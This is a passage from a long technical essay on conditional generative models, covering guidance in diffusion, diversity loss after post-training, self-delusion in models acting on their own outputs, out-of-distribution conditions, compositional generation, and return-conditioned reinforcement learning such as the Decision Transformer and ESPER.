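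Developers accept this loss of variety because ordinary conditional sampling from diffusion models tends to produce incoherent images that don't match the caption well. Bradley and Nakkiran write in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) that nobody is sure why ordinary sampling has these problems.

They also proved that guidance doesn't generally sample from the tilted distribution, so the usual explanation is wrong. Guidance applies the tilt separately at each noise level. Tilting a distribution after adding noise isn't the same as adding noise to a tilted one, so the steps don't produce the intended distribution.

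Bradley and Nakkiran worked out an example exactly. The "images" are single numbers that follow a Gaussian with variance 2, or variance 1 when the condition holds. The table compares the tilted target with the output of two common samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which adds none after the start.

| Guidance weight γ | Variance of tilted target | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
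|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The formulas for the columns are 2/(γ + 1), (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) and 2^(1−γ). The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance, but with it they produce different distributions, both narrower than the target. These calculations use the exact scores, so the mismatch doesn't come from errors in training. In a second example, with two separate clusters of numbers, guidance also moved the output away from the centre of the requested cluster.

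Bradley and Nakkiran describe guidance with DDPM more accurately. In the limit of very small steps, each step combines ordinary conditional denoising with a random correction towards a tilted distribution of weight 2γ − 1, where γ is the nominal guidance weight. A nominal weight of 3 therefore gives corrections with a weight of 5. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) cites later work showing that guidance recovers the exact conditional distribution as the number of dimensions goes to infinity, but still shifts the mean and variance in finite dimensions. It is therefore risky to infer from one-dimensional examples how much variety real images lose.

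### Variety after post-training

Post-training also commonly makes a model's outputs more alike. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether useful information disappears as a result. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the chat version, taking five answers to each of 434 controversial questions, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. The average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model.

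Much of what the chat model left out was of little use. The base model's answers included irrelevant text and fragments of computer code. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, the base answers that contained the most information absent from the chat model's answers tended to score lowest for helpfulness. On the controversial questions, the base model usually said yes or no, while the chat model more often explained both sides. The chat model's answers were more than ten times as long on average, so a single answer could include points that had been spread over several base-model answers. Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and the combining of information in longer answers largely explain the apparent loss of diversity.

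The ratio property helps explain this finding. Suppose a base model answers yes 50 per cent of the time, answers no 30 per cent of the time, and gives both sides the other 20 per cent. Conditioning exactly on "presents both sides" would remove all the plain yes and no answers. The outputs would become more alike because the user asked for something narrower, even though the remaining answers kept their relative proportions. A drop in variety is therefore not enough to show that post-training has distorted the distribution.

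Lake and colleagues tested small models from 2023 and used GPT-4 to judge which information was missing and how helpful it was. The chat model's position varied less when they asked the same question again. This matters for simulating a population, because a balanced essay can't replace a mix of people who say yes and people who say no.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the distribution of people's answers to multiple-choice questions, using 20 datasets with participants from around the world. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant doing no better than giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

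In a comparison of 13 base models with their post-trained versions, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as human disagreement increased (correlation −0.94), and on the most divisive questions post-training made the predictions worse.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues read the base models' predictions directly from token probabilities, but had the post-trained models state percentages in words. They chose the method that suited each type of model, but some of the difference in results could come from the method. A statistical analysis attributed a gain of 6.5 points to the direct effect of post-training, probably through better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to more concentrated answers. Overall, post-training still helped the larger models.

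The two studies measure different things, so both conclusions can be right. Post-training may keep most of the useful content of open-ended answers while making models worse at reproducing how often people choose each option. Reward training with a KL penalty could cause this second effect by favouring the highest-scoring answers, but other kinds of fine-tuning need not. *SimBench* also tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur improved on its base model while preserving more of the disagreement, but it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

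### Treating a model's own output as evidence

When a language model writes a complete document, it should condition on the tokens it has already generated. If a character in a story says the restaurant serves tacos, the rest of the story should be consistent with that.

Problems arise when the model acts in a world its words don't control. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a frog and the other a prize, which is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show the expert's choice and the result, but not what the expert knew.

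In these recordings, whoever opens box 1 finds the prize there. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it should conclude that the prize is in box 1:

p(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = 1

Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like the expert's, it again becomes certain that it will find the prize. But a random choice contains no information about the boxes, and the true probability is still one half:

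p(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = p(prize in 1) = 1/2

The notation do(…), from causal inference, marks an intervention, in which someone sets the action from outside instead of observing it. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion.

Even contrary evidence may not correct it. In another example, a player has five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model trained on the expert's games initially gives each machine a 20 per cent chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing.

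If the model counts its own choice as evidence, the weight for machine 3 being the best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each of the other four is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability for machine 3 is then

0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) ≈ 33%

The model has become more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it leaves out the expert's habits and uses only the result:

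0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 8%

Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round games with each method. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three games. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every game.

A chatbot can make the same mistake in conversation. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. If a chatbot generates that sentence as a guess and then treats it as though an informed person had written it, it will continue as if the guess were true. The error is small when the conversation already contains the relevant facts, such as a menu the user has pasted in. It disappears when the people who wrote the training text had no information that the model lacks.

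Recordings of experts aren't enough in general to remove the error, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's own choices. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts supplies the correct action at each step. Training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action low probability, but the history records the model's own action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) also finds that later training on the right distribution can remove the delusion, and that this may need little data because the model has already learned the structure of the task.

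*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long tasks, where models make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the context. The paper calls this self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem, but keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped. A plausible explanation is that a transcript full of mistakes is evidence of a careless author, and the model continues as that author would. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same problem in the original experiments, but letting a model reason before each answer removed it.

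## What makes a condition out-of-distribution, and what networks do with it

Almost no useful prompt appears verbatim in the training data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, and a training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them. New wording alone therefore doesn't make a condition out-of-distribution.

Genewein and colleagues' networks for predicting coin flips show why new strings are usually harmless. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 flips, so a test sequence is almost certainly new. But the best prediction depends only on the number of flips and the number of heads, and training covers those counts well. The effect of a new prompt likewise depends on whether the features relevant to its continuation are familiar. This is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the features a large network uses.

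### Five kinds of unfamiliar condition

Suppose a model trains only on an archive of weather reports from European cities. A condition could be unfamiliar to it in at least five ways.

| Case | Example | What the archive contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | Snow in Rome in April | A handful of such reports |
| New combination of familiar parts | Hail in Lisbon at night | Reports of hail, of Lisbon and of night weather, but none with all three |
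| Value beyond the observed range | A gust of 400 km/h | No gust above 250 km/h |
| Contradiction of what the model has learned | A pond that froze at 30 °C | Thousands of frozen ponds, all near or below 0 °C |
| Input with no meaning in the data | "The glorp in Madrid is seven" | Nothing that says what a glorp is |

Whether a condition is out-of-distribution depends on the model as well as the prompt. A prompt about a tornado with winds of 400 km/h is in-distribution for a model trained on the whole web, which has plenty of text about such tornadoes. A request for a higher reward than any in the training data, or for a page from a future year, goes beyond the observed range.

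### Why the data don't settle the answer

Snow in Rome in April has a small but positive probability in the archive, so p(x|c) is defined. The other four conditions have probability zero there, so p(x|c) is undefined for them, as it was for the letter that opened with "Greetings, Martian".

A natural repair is to condition on something slightly broader than c, which has positive probability, and then narrow it down to c. Mathematicians usually condition on an exact value of a continuous quantity this way, but the result can depend on how they narrow it. Suppose we draw X and Y independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and condition on X = Y. If we require the difference between them to be below some small ε, X is uniform in the limit as ε goes to 0, with an average of 1/2. If we instead require the ratio Y/X to be within ε of 1, more values of Y qualify when X is large, so the limiting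 density of X is 2x, with an average of 2/3. This is a version of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

The weather archive has the same problem. We could treat the 400 km/h gust as an extreme storm, which suggests a report of severe damage, or as an extremely implausible reading, which suggests a note about a broken instrument. The archive doesn't determine which interpretation is right, but the model will still write a report.

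A network can also learn a rare condition poorly. If a condition holds in one document in a billion, and the network's log loss on those documents is 10 higher than necessary, the average loss rises by only 0.00000001.

Even a perfect fit to the data leaves many possible rules. Suppose the training examples pair the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The rule y = 2x fits them, but so does

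y = 2x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

for any value of k, because the extra term is zero at all four inputs. At x = 5 the prediction is 10 + 24k, which can be any number at all. Most people would choose k = 0 because it is simpler, but that preference doesn't come from the four examples.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran a visual version of this test. They trained a video generator on red balls and blue squares moving at constant speed. At least three rules fit those videos: objects keep both their colour and shape, colour determines shape, or shape determines colour. The researchers then gave the model opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so a blue ball became a blue square straight after the opening frames.

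Similar tests with other pairs of properties gave a consistent order of priority: colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. The videos of red balls and blue squares gave no reason to prefer the colour rule, so the preference must have come from the network and how it was trained.

### Falling back on an average

Some networks largely ignore unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify images and text or to predict numbers, then tested them on inputs less and less like the training data, such as digits rotated by larger and larger angles. The predictions drifted towards the best answer possible without using the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of each of the ten digits, that answer is a probability of 10 per cent for each digit.

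Their explanation is that the later layers of a network respond mainly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

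That answer depends on the loss. In one experiment, a correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, which is worse than declining. A network trained to predict these points therefore declined more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data. The two earned similar scores on familiar images, so nobody could have predicted the difference from those scores alone.

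The pattern held across eight datasets, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network. The short, meaningless prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found are a similar exception in language models, because they can drastically change a prediction. An input with no meaning in the data can therefore have almost no effect or a very large one.

These experiments used networks that classify or predict, not generators. A generator that ignored its condition would sample from the unconditional distribution p(x). For example, given a prompt about the glorp in Madrid, the weather model would write an ordinary weather report. Averaging the outputs is a different failure, because the average may not resemble any real example. If half the known drugs raise a gene's activity by 4 units and half lower it by 4, the average prediction for a new drug is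 no change, which is wrong for every known drug.

In *Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions*, Rubbi, Akbarnejad and colleagues (2026) say that generators that predict how cells respond to untested drugs often produce samples that are too close to an average or lack the effects specific to the new drug. They work on flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move random noise step by step until it looks like data.

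They attribute the problem to the starting noise. Standard models draw it from the same Gaussian distribution for every drug, so the network in effect has to learn a separate route for each one. Their method instead chooses a starting distribution for each drug from its description, and similar drugs get similar starting points. They report better results on unseen conditions than standard flow matching across eight datasets, including cell images, gene activity and rotated letters.

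This is better evidence that the remedy works than that the diagnosis is correct, because a model can improve even if averaging was not its main fault. They also assume that new conditions come from the same overall distribution as the training conditions, which makes the task easier than extrapolating beyond the observed range.

### Copying the nearest case

Kang, Yue and colleagues tested values outside the training range with simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. They trained their generators from scratch, so they knew exactly which speeds and sizes the training data included. They conditioned the generators on the first three frames of each video, which are enough to work out the speed.

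For constant motion within the training range, a 310-million-parameter video model had an average speed error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos. The measurement method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

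When the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls, a medium-speed ball tended to slow down or speed up until it matched one of the two groups. Narrowing the gap in the training speeds mostly removed this error. For collisions, errors were small when the missing speeds were surrounded by speeds in the training data, and large outside that region.

The researchers conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning the law of motion. In another test, they trained a model on videos of fast balls moving in both directions, and a slow ball moving right sometimes reversed direction. They suggest that the model had matched it to a video of a ball moving left. But a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 (a difference of 1.5) than to one moving left at 2.5 (a difference of 3.5). If the model was copying the closest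 example, closeness must have depended on something other than the difference in velocity.

Later experiments with pretrained models suggest the opposite. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six existing video generators to show a lamp swinging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The lamps in the 5,206 adaptation videos swung like pendulums between 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. They then tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, and calculated the pendulum length that would produce each generated swing.

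For three of the six models, that length was always outside the range of the adaptation videos, in the correct direction. For a fourth, this was true in at least 33 of 36 tests. These models therefore weren't simply copying the nearest pendulum in the videos. The most accurate model, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest length in the videos was 14 to 17 per cent away.

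Li and colleagues also trained two generators on the same videos without pretraining. On ordinary test cases, these generators' errors were about half as large as Wan's, but the generators went beyond the range of lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests. When the first frame showed three hanging objects, both merged them into one object in the centre, where every lamp in the videos had been. All six pretrained models kept the objects apart.

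Pretraining may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. General video collections probably include swinging objects of many sizes, so the model may have seen something like a 1.76-metre pendulum before, even though the adaptation videos didn't include one. Pretraining alone wasn't enough, since none of the six models could produce a normal swing in 60 tests before adaptation. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the extrapolation depended on examples from pretraining. Training from scratch, as Kang, Yue and colleagues did, avoids this uncertainty, but the results are less applicable to the models people use.

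The lamps also provide a test of a rare condition. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing:

T ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ²/16)

Here θ is the largest angle in radians and T₀ is the period of a very small swing. With the smaller terms included, a swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees. Only 1 per cent of the two-second training clips had swings beyond 45 degrees, but five of the six models reproduced the longer period when they continued a two-second clip of a real swing.

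The results changed when the models received a single still picture of the lamp at a wide angle. Wan reproduced the effect in three of four runs, but two other models left the lamp motionless in the air in all 40 trials at 60 degrees. In the training videos, lamps always hung at rest at the start of a recording. So a model can learn a rule and still fail to apply it when the condition takes an unfamiliar form.

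### Combining familiar parts

Models often handle new combinations of familiar elements better than values outside the training range. Kang, Yue and colleagues built scenes in which a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as bars, jars and standing sticks, fell and collided. They held back ten of the 70 possible combinations of four types for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible.

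| Combinations in training | Impossible-looking videos, familiar combinations | Impossible-looking videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the first row already covered every possible pair of objects, so seeing all the parts and pairs wasn't enough. The number of videos grew from 600,000 to 6 million as the number of combinations increased, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. Model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on 60 combinations made impossible-looking videos 24 per cent of the time.

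The models could also combine events in sequence. After training on separate videos of two balls colliding and of a ball bouncing off a wall, one model correctly showed a collision followed by a bounce. Longer or more realistic chains are harder. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning for video models, found generally lower scores when one physical law had to take over from another. Each stage can begin correctly only if the position and speed at the end of the previous stage are right.

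In these tests, a single network received the whole scene as one condition. Park and colleagues describe a small image generator that had a similar advantage and learned to draw small blue circles without having seen any. Combining conditions that a model has learned separately is harder.

### "Catastrophic Compositional Generation"

A laboratory may know how cells respond to each of two drugs but have no data on the two together. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires et al., 2026) tested whether a diffusion model can generate samples for such a combination from what it has learned about each condition separately.

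Let p₀ be the distribution for untreated cells, p₁ the distribution with the first drug and p₂ the distribution with the second. The target is

p*(x) = p₁(x) · p₂(x) / (p₀(x) · Z)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see where this comes from, split each cell's measurements into x₁ and x₂. Suppose the first drug changes only the distribution of x₁, to q₁, and the second changes only how x₂ depends on x₁, to q₂. Then

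p₁ · p₂ / p₀ = [q₁(x₁) · p₀(x₂|x₁)] · [p₀(x₁) · q₂(x₂|x₁)] / [p₀(x₁) · p₀(x₂|x₁)] = q₁(x₁) · q₂(x₂|x₁)

The untreated terms cancel, and the effects of both drugs remain.

Diffusion models work with scores, which are gradients of log probabilities, so multiplying and dividing distributions becomes adding and subtracting scores:

combined score = score₁ + score₂ − score₀

This can go wrong in two ways. The equation is exact for clean data but generally not for the noisy versions that a diffusion model works through, which is the same difficulty Bradley and Nakkiran found with guidance. The network's scores are also only estimates. Feynman–Kac correction addresses the first problem by adapting sequential Monte Carlo to diffusion models. In theory, using more particles should improve the result.

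The simplest experiment used points on a plane, where the researchers could calculate the exact scores. One source was a Gaussian with variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other had these values the other way round. For Gaussians centred on the same point, the variance v* of the target in each direction follows from

1/v* = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ − 1/v₀

If the base has variance 10 in both directions, the target has variance 1 in both, and its points lie where training examples are plentiful. If the base has variance 1, the target has variance 10 in both directions, and about one target point in ten is more than 3.16 units from the centre both horizontally and vertically. Only about one point in 2,000 from either source and one in 400,000 from the base are that far out, so the model has to work mostly where it has had little training.

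The table gives the distance between generated points and the target, so lower is better. The learned scores come from 10,000 training samples, and the results are averages over 30 training runs. In the rows marked "separate", each condition affects a different direction and adding scores is exact even with noise. In the rows marked "interacting", a different base variance (20 or 1.1) makes the addition inexact.

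| Target | Learned scores, 1 particle | Learned scores, 256 particles | Exact scores, 1 particle | Exact scores, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, separate | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Familiar, interacting | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Unfamiliar, separate | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Unfamiliar, interacting | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

The third row shows the cause most clearly. Its target is 3.16 times as wide as the first row's, so an error of 0.112 is about as good a fit as 0.035 in the first row. The method therefore works just as well for an unfamiliar target when the scores are exact, but with learned scores the error is 3.5 times as large. The formula and the sampler are the same in both cases, so the extra error must come from the network's estimates in regions with few training examples. More data reduced the error only slowly, from 0.966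 with 100 training samples to 0.395 with 10,000.

The correction made the learned model about seven times worse. Soiffer and colleagues prove that when the conditions are separate and the scores are exact, all particles should keep equal weights. Any difference in weight therefore comes from errors in the learned scores, and resampling makes more copies of the particles that those errors weight too heavily. In the fourth row, the correction worked as designed only with exact scores.

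A harder test, with distributions made of several clusters, gave a less clear result. For an unfamiliar target, the error was 2.671 with learned scores and still 1.467 with exact scores and 256 particles, so the sampling method also accounted for much of the error.

The next experiment tested whether the model could combine a couch and a coffee table in realistic images of rooms. The correction helped it do so when the training images included many rooms with both objects. In the unfamiliar setting, 95 per cent of the base images showed empty rooms, 95 per cent of one source showed only a couch, and 95 per cent of the other only a table. Within each set, the remaining types of room made up about 1.7 per cent each. In this setting, the model never generated a couch and a table together, and many images were badly warped.

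Soiffer and colleagues treat the missing pairs as a failure because they expect almost all of the target to be rooms with both objects. But by their own formula and proportions, such rooms should make up less than 1 per cent of the target. Rooms with both objects have a weight of 0.017 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017, while rooms with only a couch and rooms with only a table each have a weight of 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95. The warping is better evidence of a problem, since a correct sample would look like an ordinary room.

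These results apply to standard diffusion models that combine conditions only when generating. The paper conjectures more broadly that, in certain settings, no sampling method could efficiently fix the problem. Training a separate network for each condition increased the estimation error, so sharing one network seems to help. The paper suggests changing the architecture or training instead of the sampler.

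### When the output falls apart

Warped rooms are an example of incoherent output, which matches neither the condition nor the training data. An older experiment shows that small changes in method can determine whether this happens. In *Transflow Learning*, Gambardella, Baydin and Torr (2019) used a generator that was trained on celebrity photographs and could also run backwards, turning any image into a latent code. They computed codes for images unlike the training photographs, including Rembrandt's self-portraits.

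Moving in a straight line between the codes of two such images produced many pictures that weren't faces. The researchers got recognisable faces by treating the new images as evidence and the generator's usual Gaussian as the prior. If m images have codes with an average of ζ, and λ sets how loosely the output should match them, the new distribution has

mean = (m/λ) · ζ / (m/λ + 1)

variance = 1 / (m/λ + 1)

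With λ = m, the mean lies halfway between the new images and the centre of the training distribution. The generator can then keep some features of the new images while its codes stay fairly close to those used in training. Given 25 photographs of Barack Obama with his eyes covered, the generator produced men with neon-green bars over their eyes, although its training photographs included nothing similar.

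A model that fails on an out-of-distribution condition may also fail on ordinary ones, so it helps to test both before blaming the condition. *PFlow-T* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a small diffusion model could draw digits with a given number of holes. When the request contradicted the digit's usual shape and required at least one hole, the model succeeded only 9.7 per cent of the time. But it also met only 3.2 per cent of ordinary requests for one hole and none for two, so the contradiction doesn't explain the failure.

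### Unusual people and changed rules

A prompt that describes an unusual person gives a language model a new combination of traits. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Models were 9.7 per cent less steerable towards such personas than towards congruous ones, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead of the requested one.

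Exact conditioning wouldn't do this. The rarity of such people limits the model's evidence about their other opinions, but it shouldn't change the opinion stated in the condition. A model that writes the usual liberal view gives too much weight to the word "liberal" and too little to the stated opinion, much as the video generator kept the colour and changed the shape.

Models trained with human feedback were easier to steer, especially towards views associated with liberals and women, but they expressed a narrower range of views. The 9.7 per cent figure is for models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. GPT-4.1 made a related error when it predicted a false racial difference in the Baltimore survey, but that error concerned typical members of a group, not people with unusual combinations of views.

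Changing the rules of a familiar task tests whether a model can set aside something it has learned. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 = 89, but in base 9, where counting goes from 8 to 10, the answer is 100. Someone who understands carrying can adapt the method, but someone who has only memorised common sums can't. Both would do well on ordinary questions, so only the changed version shows who understands carrying.

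*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared how language models did on ordinary tasks and on versions of the same tasks with changed rules. It tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 changed tasks, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse when the rules changed, whether or not they worked step by step. They still usually scored above chance, so they had some ability to apply a task's method under new rules.

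The experiment also checked whether each model had understood the new rule, a control that the digit experiment needed. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did worse on the task, so misreading the condition can't explain most of its drop in accuracy. It seems to have relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules. These 2023 models are now far behind the best systems, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones. The paired test is still useful for newer models, because a high score on the ordinary version alone doesn't show whether a model is using a general method or one that works only under the usual rules.

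## Asking for higher rewards or skill than the data contain

When a training label is a number, such as a score or a reward, a user can ask for a higher value than any in the data. The user hopes the model has learned how outputs change between low and high scores and will continue the trend. Researchers have studied these requests most closely in reinforcement learning, where the label is the total reward an agent earned.

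### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained small GPT-style networks on recordings of agents playing video games and controlling simulated robots. The networks had to learn from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. Each recording, or trajectory, lists the agent's states, actions and rewards. Chen and colleagues replaced each reward with the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

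R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

If an agent earned rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence. To use it, you enter the total reward you want as the first return-to-go, carry out the action the network predicts, subtract the reward you receive to get the next return-to-go, and repeat.

In *Simulators*, janus cited the Decision Transformer against the view that a model trained to imitate can't be more capable than its demonstrators, saying that it achieved state-of-the-art results in offline reinforcement learning despite training on random trajectories. But this conflates two sets of experiments. Chen and colleagues used purely random data only in two small tasks, and the competitive benchmark results came from training on recordings of partly or fully trained agents.

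In one of the small tasks, the network was trained on 1,000 random walks through a graph of 20 points and had to find short paths to a goal. Helped by an added preference for short paths, it generated paths close to the shortest possible. Of these paths, 15.8 per cent joined pieces of walks in ways not found in the data.

In the other, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for random actions and 1.6 per cent for a network that imitated all the data. But a network that imitated only the successful trajectories did just as well, at 95.1 per cent. The data already contained roughly 300 successes, and the high target led the Decision Transformer to imitate those.

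The robot benchmarks gave a similar result. On eight datasets from mediocre agents, the Decision Transformer averaged about 55 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Imitating all the data gave about 40, and imitating the best tenth gave about 57. On four Atari games with little data, however, the Decision Transformer beat imitation of the best tenth every time. Low-scoring play probably still helped it learn how the games work.

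The transformer itself may not matter much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a much smaller, simpler network, trained with the same kind of label, matched the transformer on most of the robot tasks.

These results support a weaker claim than janus's, that a conditioned predictor can do far better than the average trajectory in its data. To do better than the best trajectory, a model would have to join good parts of different trajectories, average out individual mistakes, or continue the trend in the label beyond its recorded range. Even selecting the best trajectories is a poor strategy if their agents were just lucky.

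### When high rewards come from luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The risky action pays 1 on average. If the recorded agents chose each action half the time, Bayes' rule gives

p(risky | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

A perfectly trained model that is asked for a reward of 10 will always take the risky action and earn 1 on average, while the recorded agents averaged 3. More data wouldn't help, because the model already has the correct conditional distribution, since every agent who earned 10 took the risky action. The error is in using that distribution to choose an action. The model in Ortega and colleagues' example made a similar error when it treated its own choice of box as evidence about the prize.

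Asking for 5 would solve the problem here, but sometimes no target works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose a good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a bad action 10 per cent, but the recorded agents chose the good action only 10 per cent of the time and the bad one otherwise. The two actions are then equally common among the successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a model asked for a reward of 1 picks the good action only half the time, and a model asked for 0 almost never picks it.

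Conditioning on success still helped in this case, since it raised the success rate from 18 to 50 per cent. For a single choice with a yes-or-no result, it can never do harm. If the recorded agents chose action a with probability β(a), and it succeeds with probability q(a), the new success rate is

Σ β(a) · q(a)² / Σ β(a) · q(a) ≥ Σ β(a) · q(a)

because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses imitation of successes in these terms, as a step that improves on the behaviour in the data. The choice between 5 and a chance of 10 has no such protection, because the request is for a particular amount and not for success.

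In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested what happens when some of the high rewards in the data come from luck. In their gambling task, one action always pays 1, and two others are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 in half of its trials, so a third of the trajectories that earned 1 came from gambling. With the target reward that worked best, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while always taking the safe action would have earned 1.

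They also proved when a goal z is safe to condition on. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model reliably achieves z if and only if

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, z)

Knowing that the agent achieved the goal must not help predict what the environment did. The target of 10 fails this test because a risky action wins 10 per cent of the time overall but 100 per cent of the time among trajectories that earned 10.

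Their remedy, called ESPER, changes the labels in three steps.

1. A network sorts the trajectories into groups. A second network tries to predict the environment's next state from the group, and training penalizes the first network whenever the group helps. The groups must still help predict the agent's actions, which stops the first network from putting everything in one group.
2. Each trajectory gets the average return of its group as its label.
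3. A Decision Transformer trains on the new labels.

In the example above, the safe trajectories would form one group labeled 5, and the risky ones, both winning and losing, would form another labeled 1. The better action would then have the highest label.

ESPER earned the full 1.0 in the gambling task. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where making a 128 tile earns a reward of 1, it scored 0.81. The ordinary Decision Transformer scored 0.57, and increasing its data twentyfold to 5 million steps didn't help. Conservative Q-Learning, a standard method that estimates the average future reward of each action, scored 0.70.

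ESPER depends on predicting the environment reasonably well, and its results can vary with the grouping it learns. It also doesn't take the model beyond its data. In the game 2048, the labels it learned matched the skill levels of the players who produced the recordings.

### When return conditioning is guaranteed to work

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the method works under three conditions. Let β be the behaviour that produced the data, g the return of a trajectory, and f(s) the target in state s. The task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

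| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Return coverage | P_β(g = f(s₁) given s₁) ≥ α | From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the trajectories earn exactly the target |
| Near determinism | P(r ≠ r(s, a) or s′ ≠ T(s, a)) ≤ ε | An action has its usual reward and next state, except with probability at most ε |
| Consistency | f(s) = f(s′) + r | The target falls by exactly the reward received |

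The average gap between the return requested and the return achieved is then

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where J(π_f) is the average return of the conditioned model. This assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

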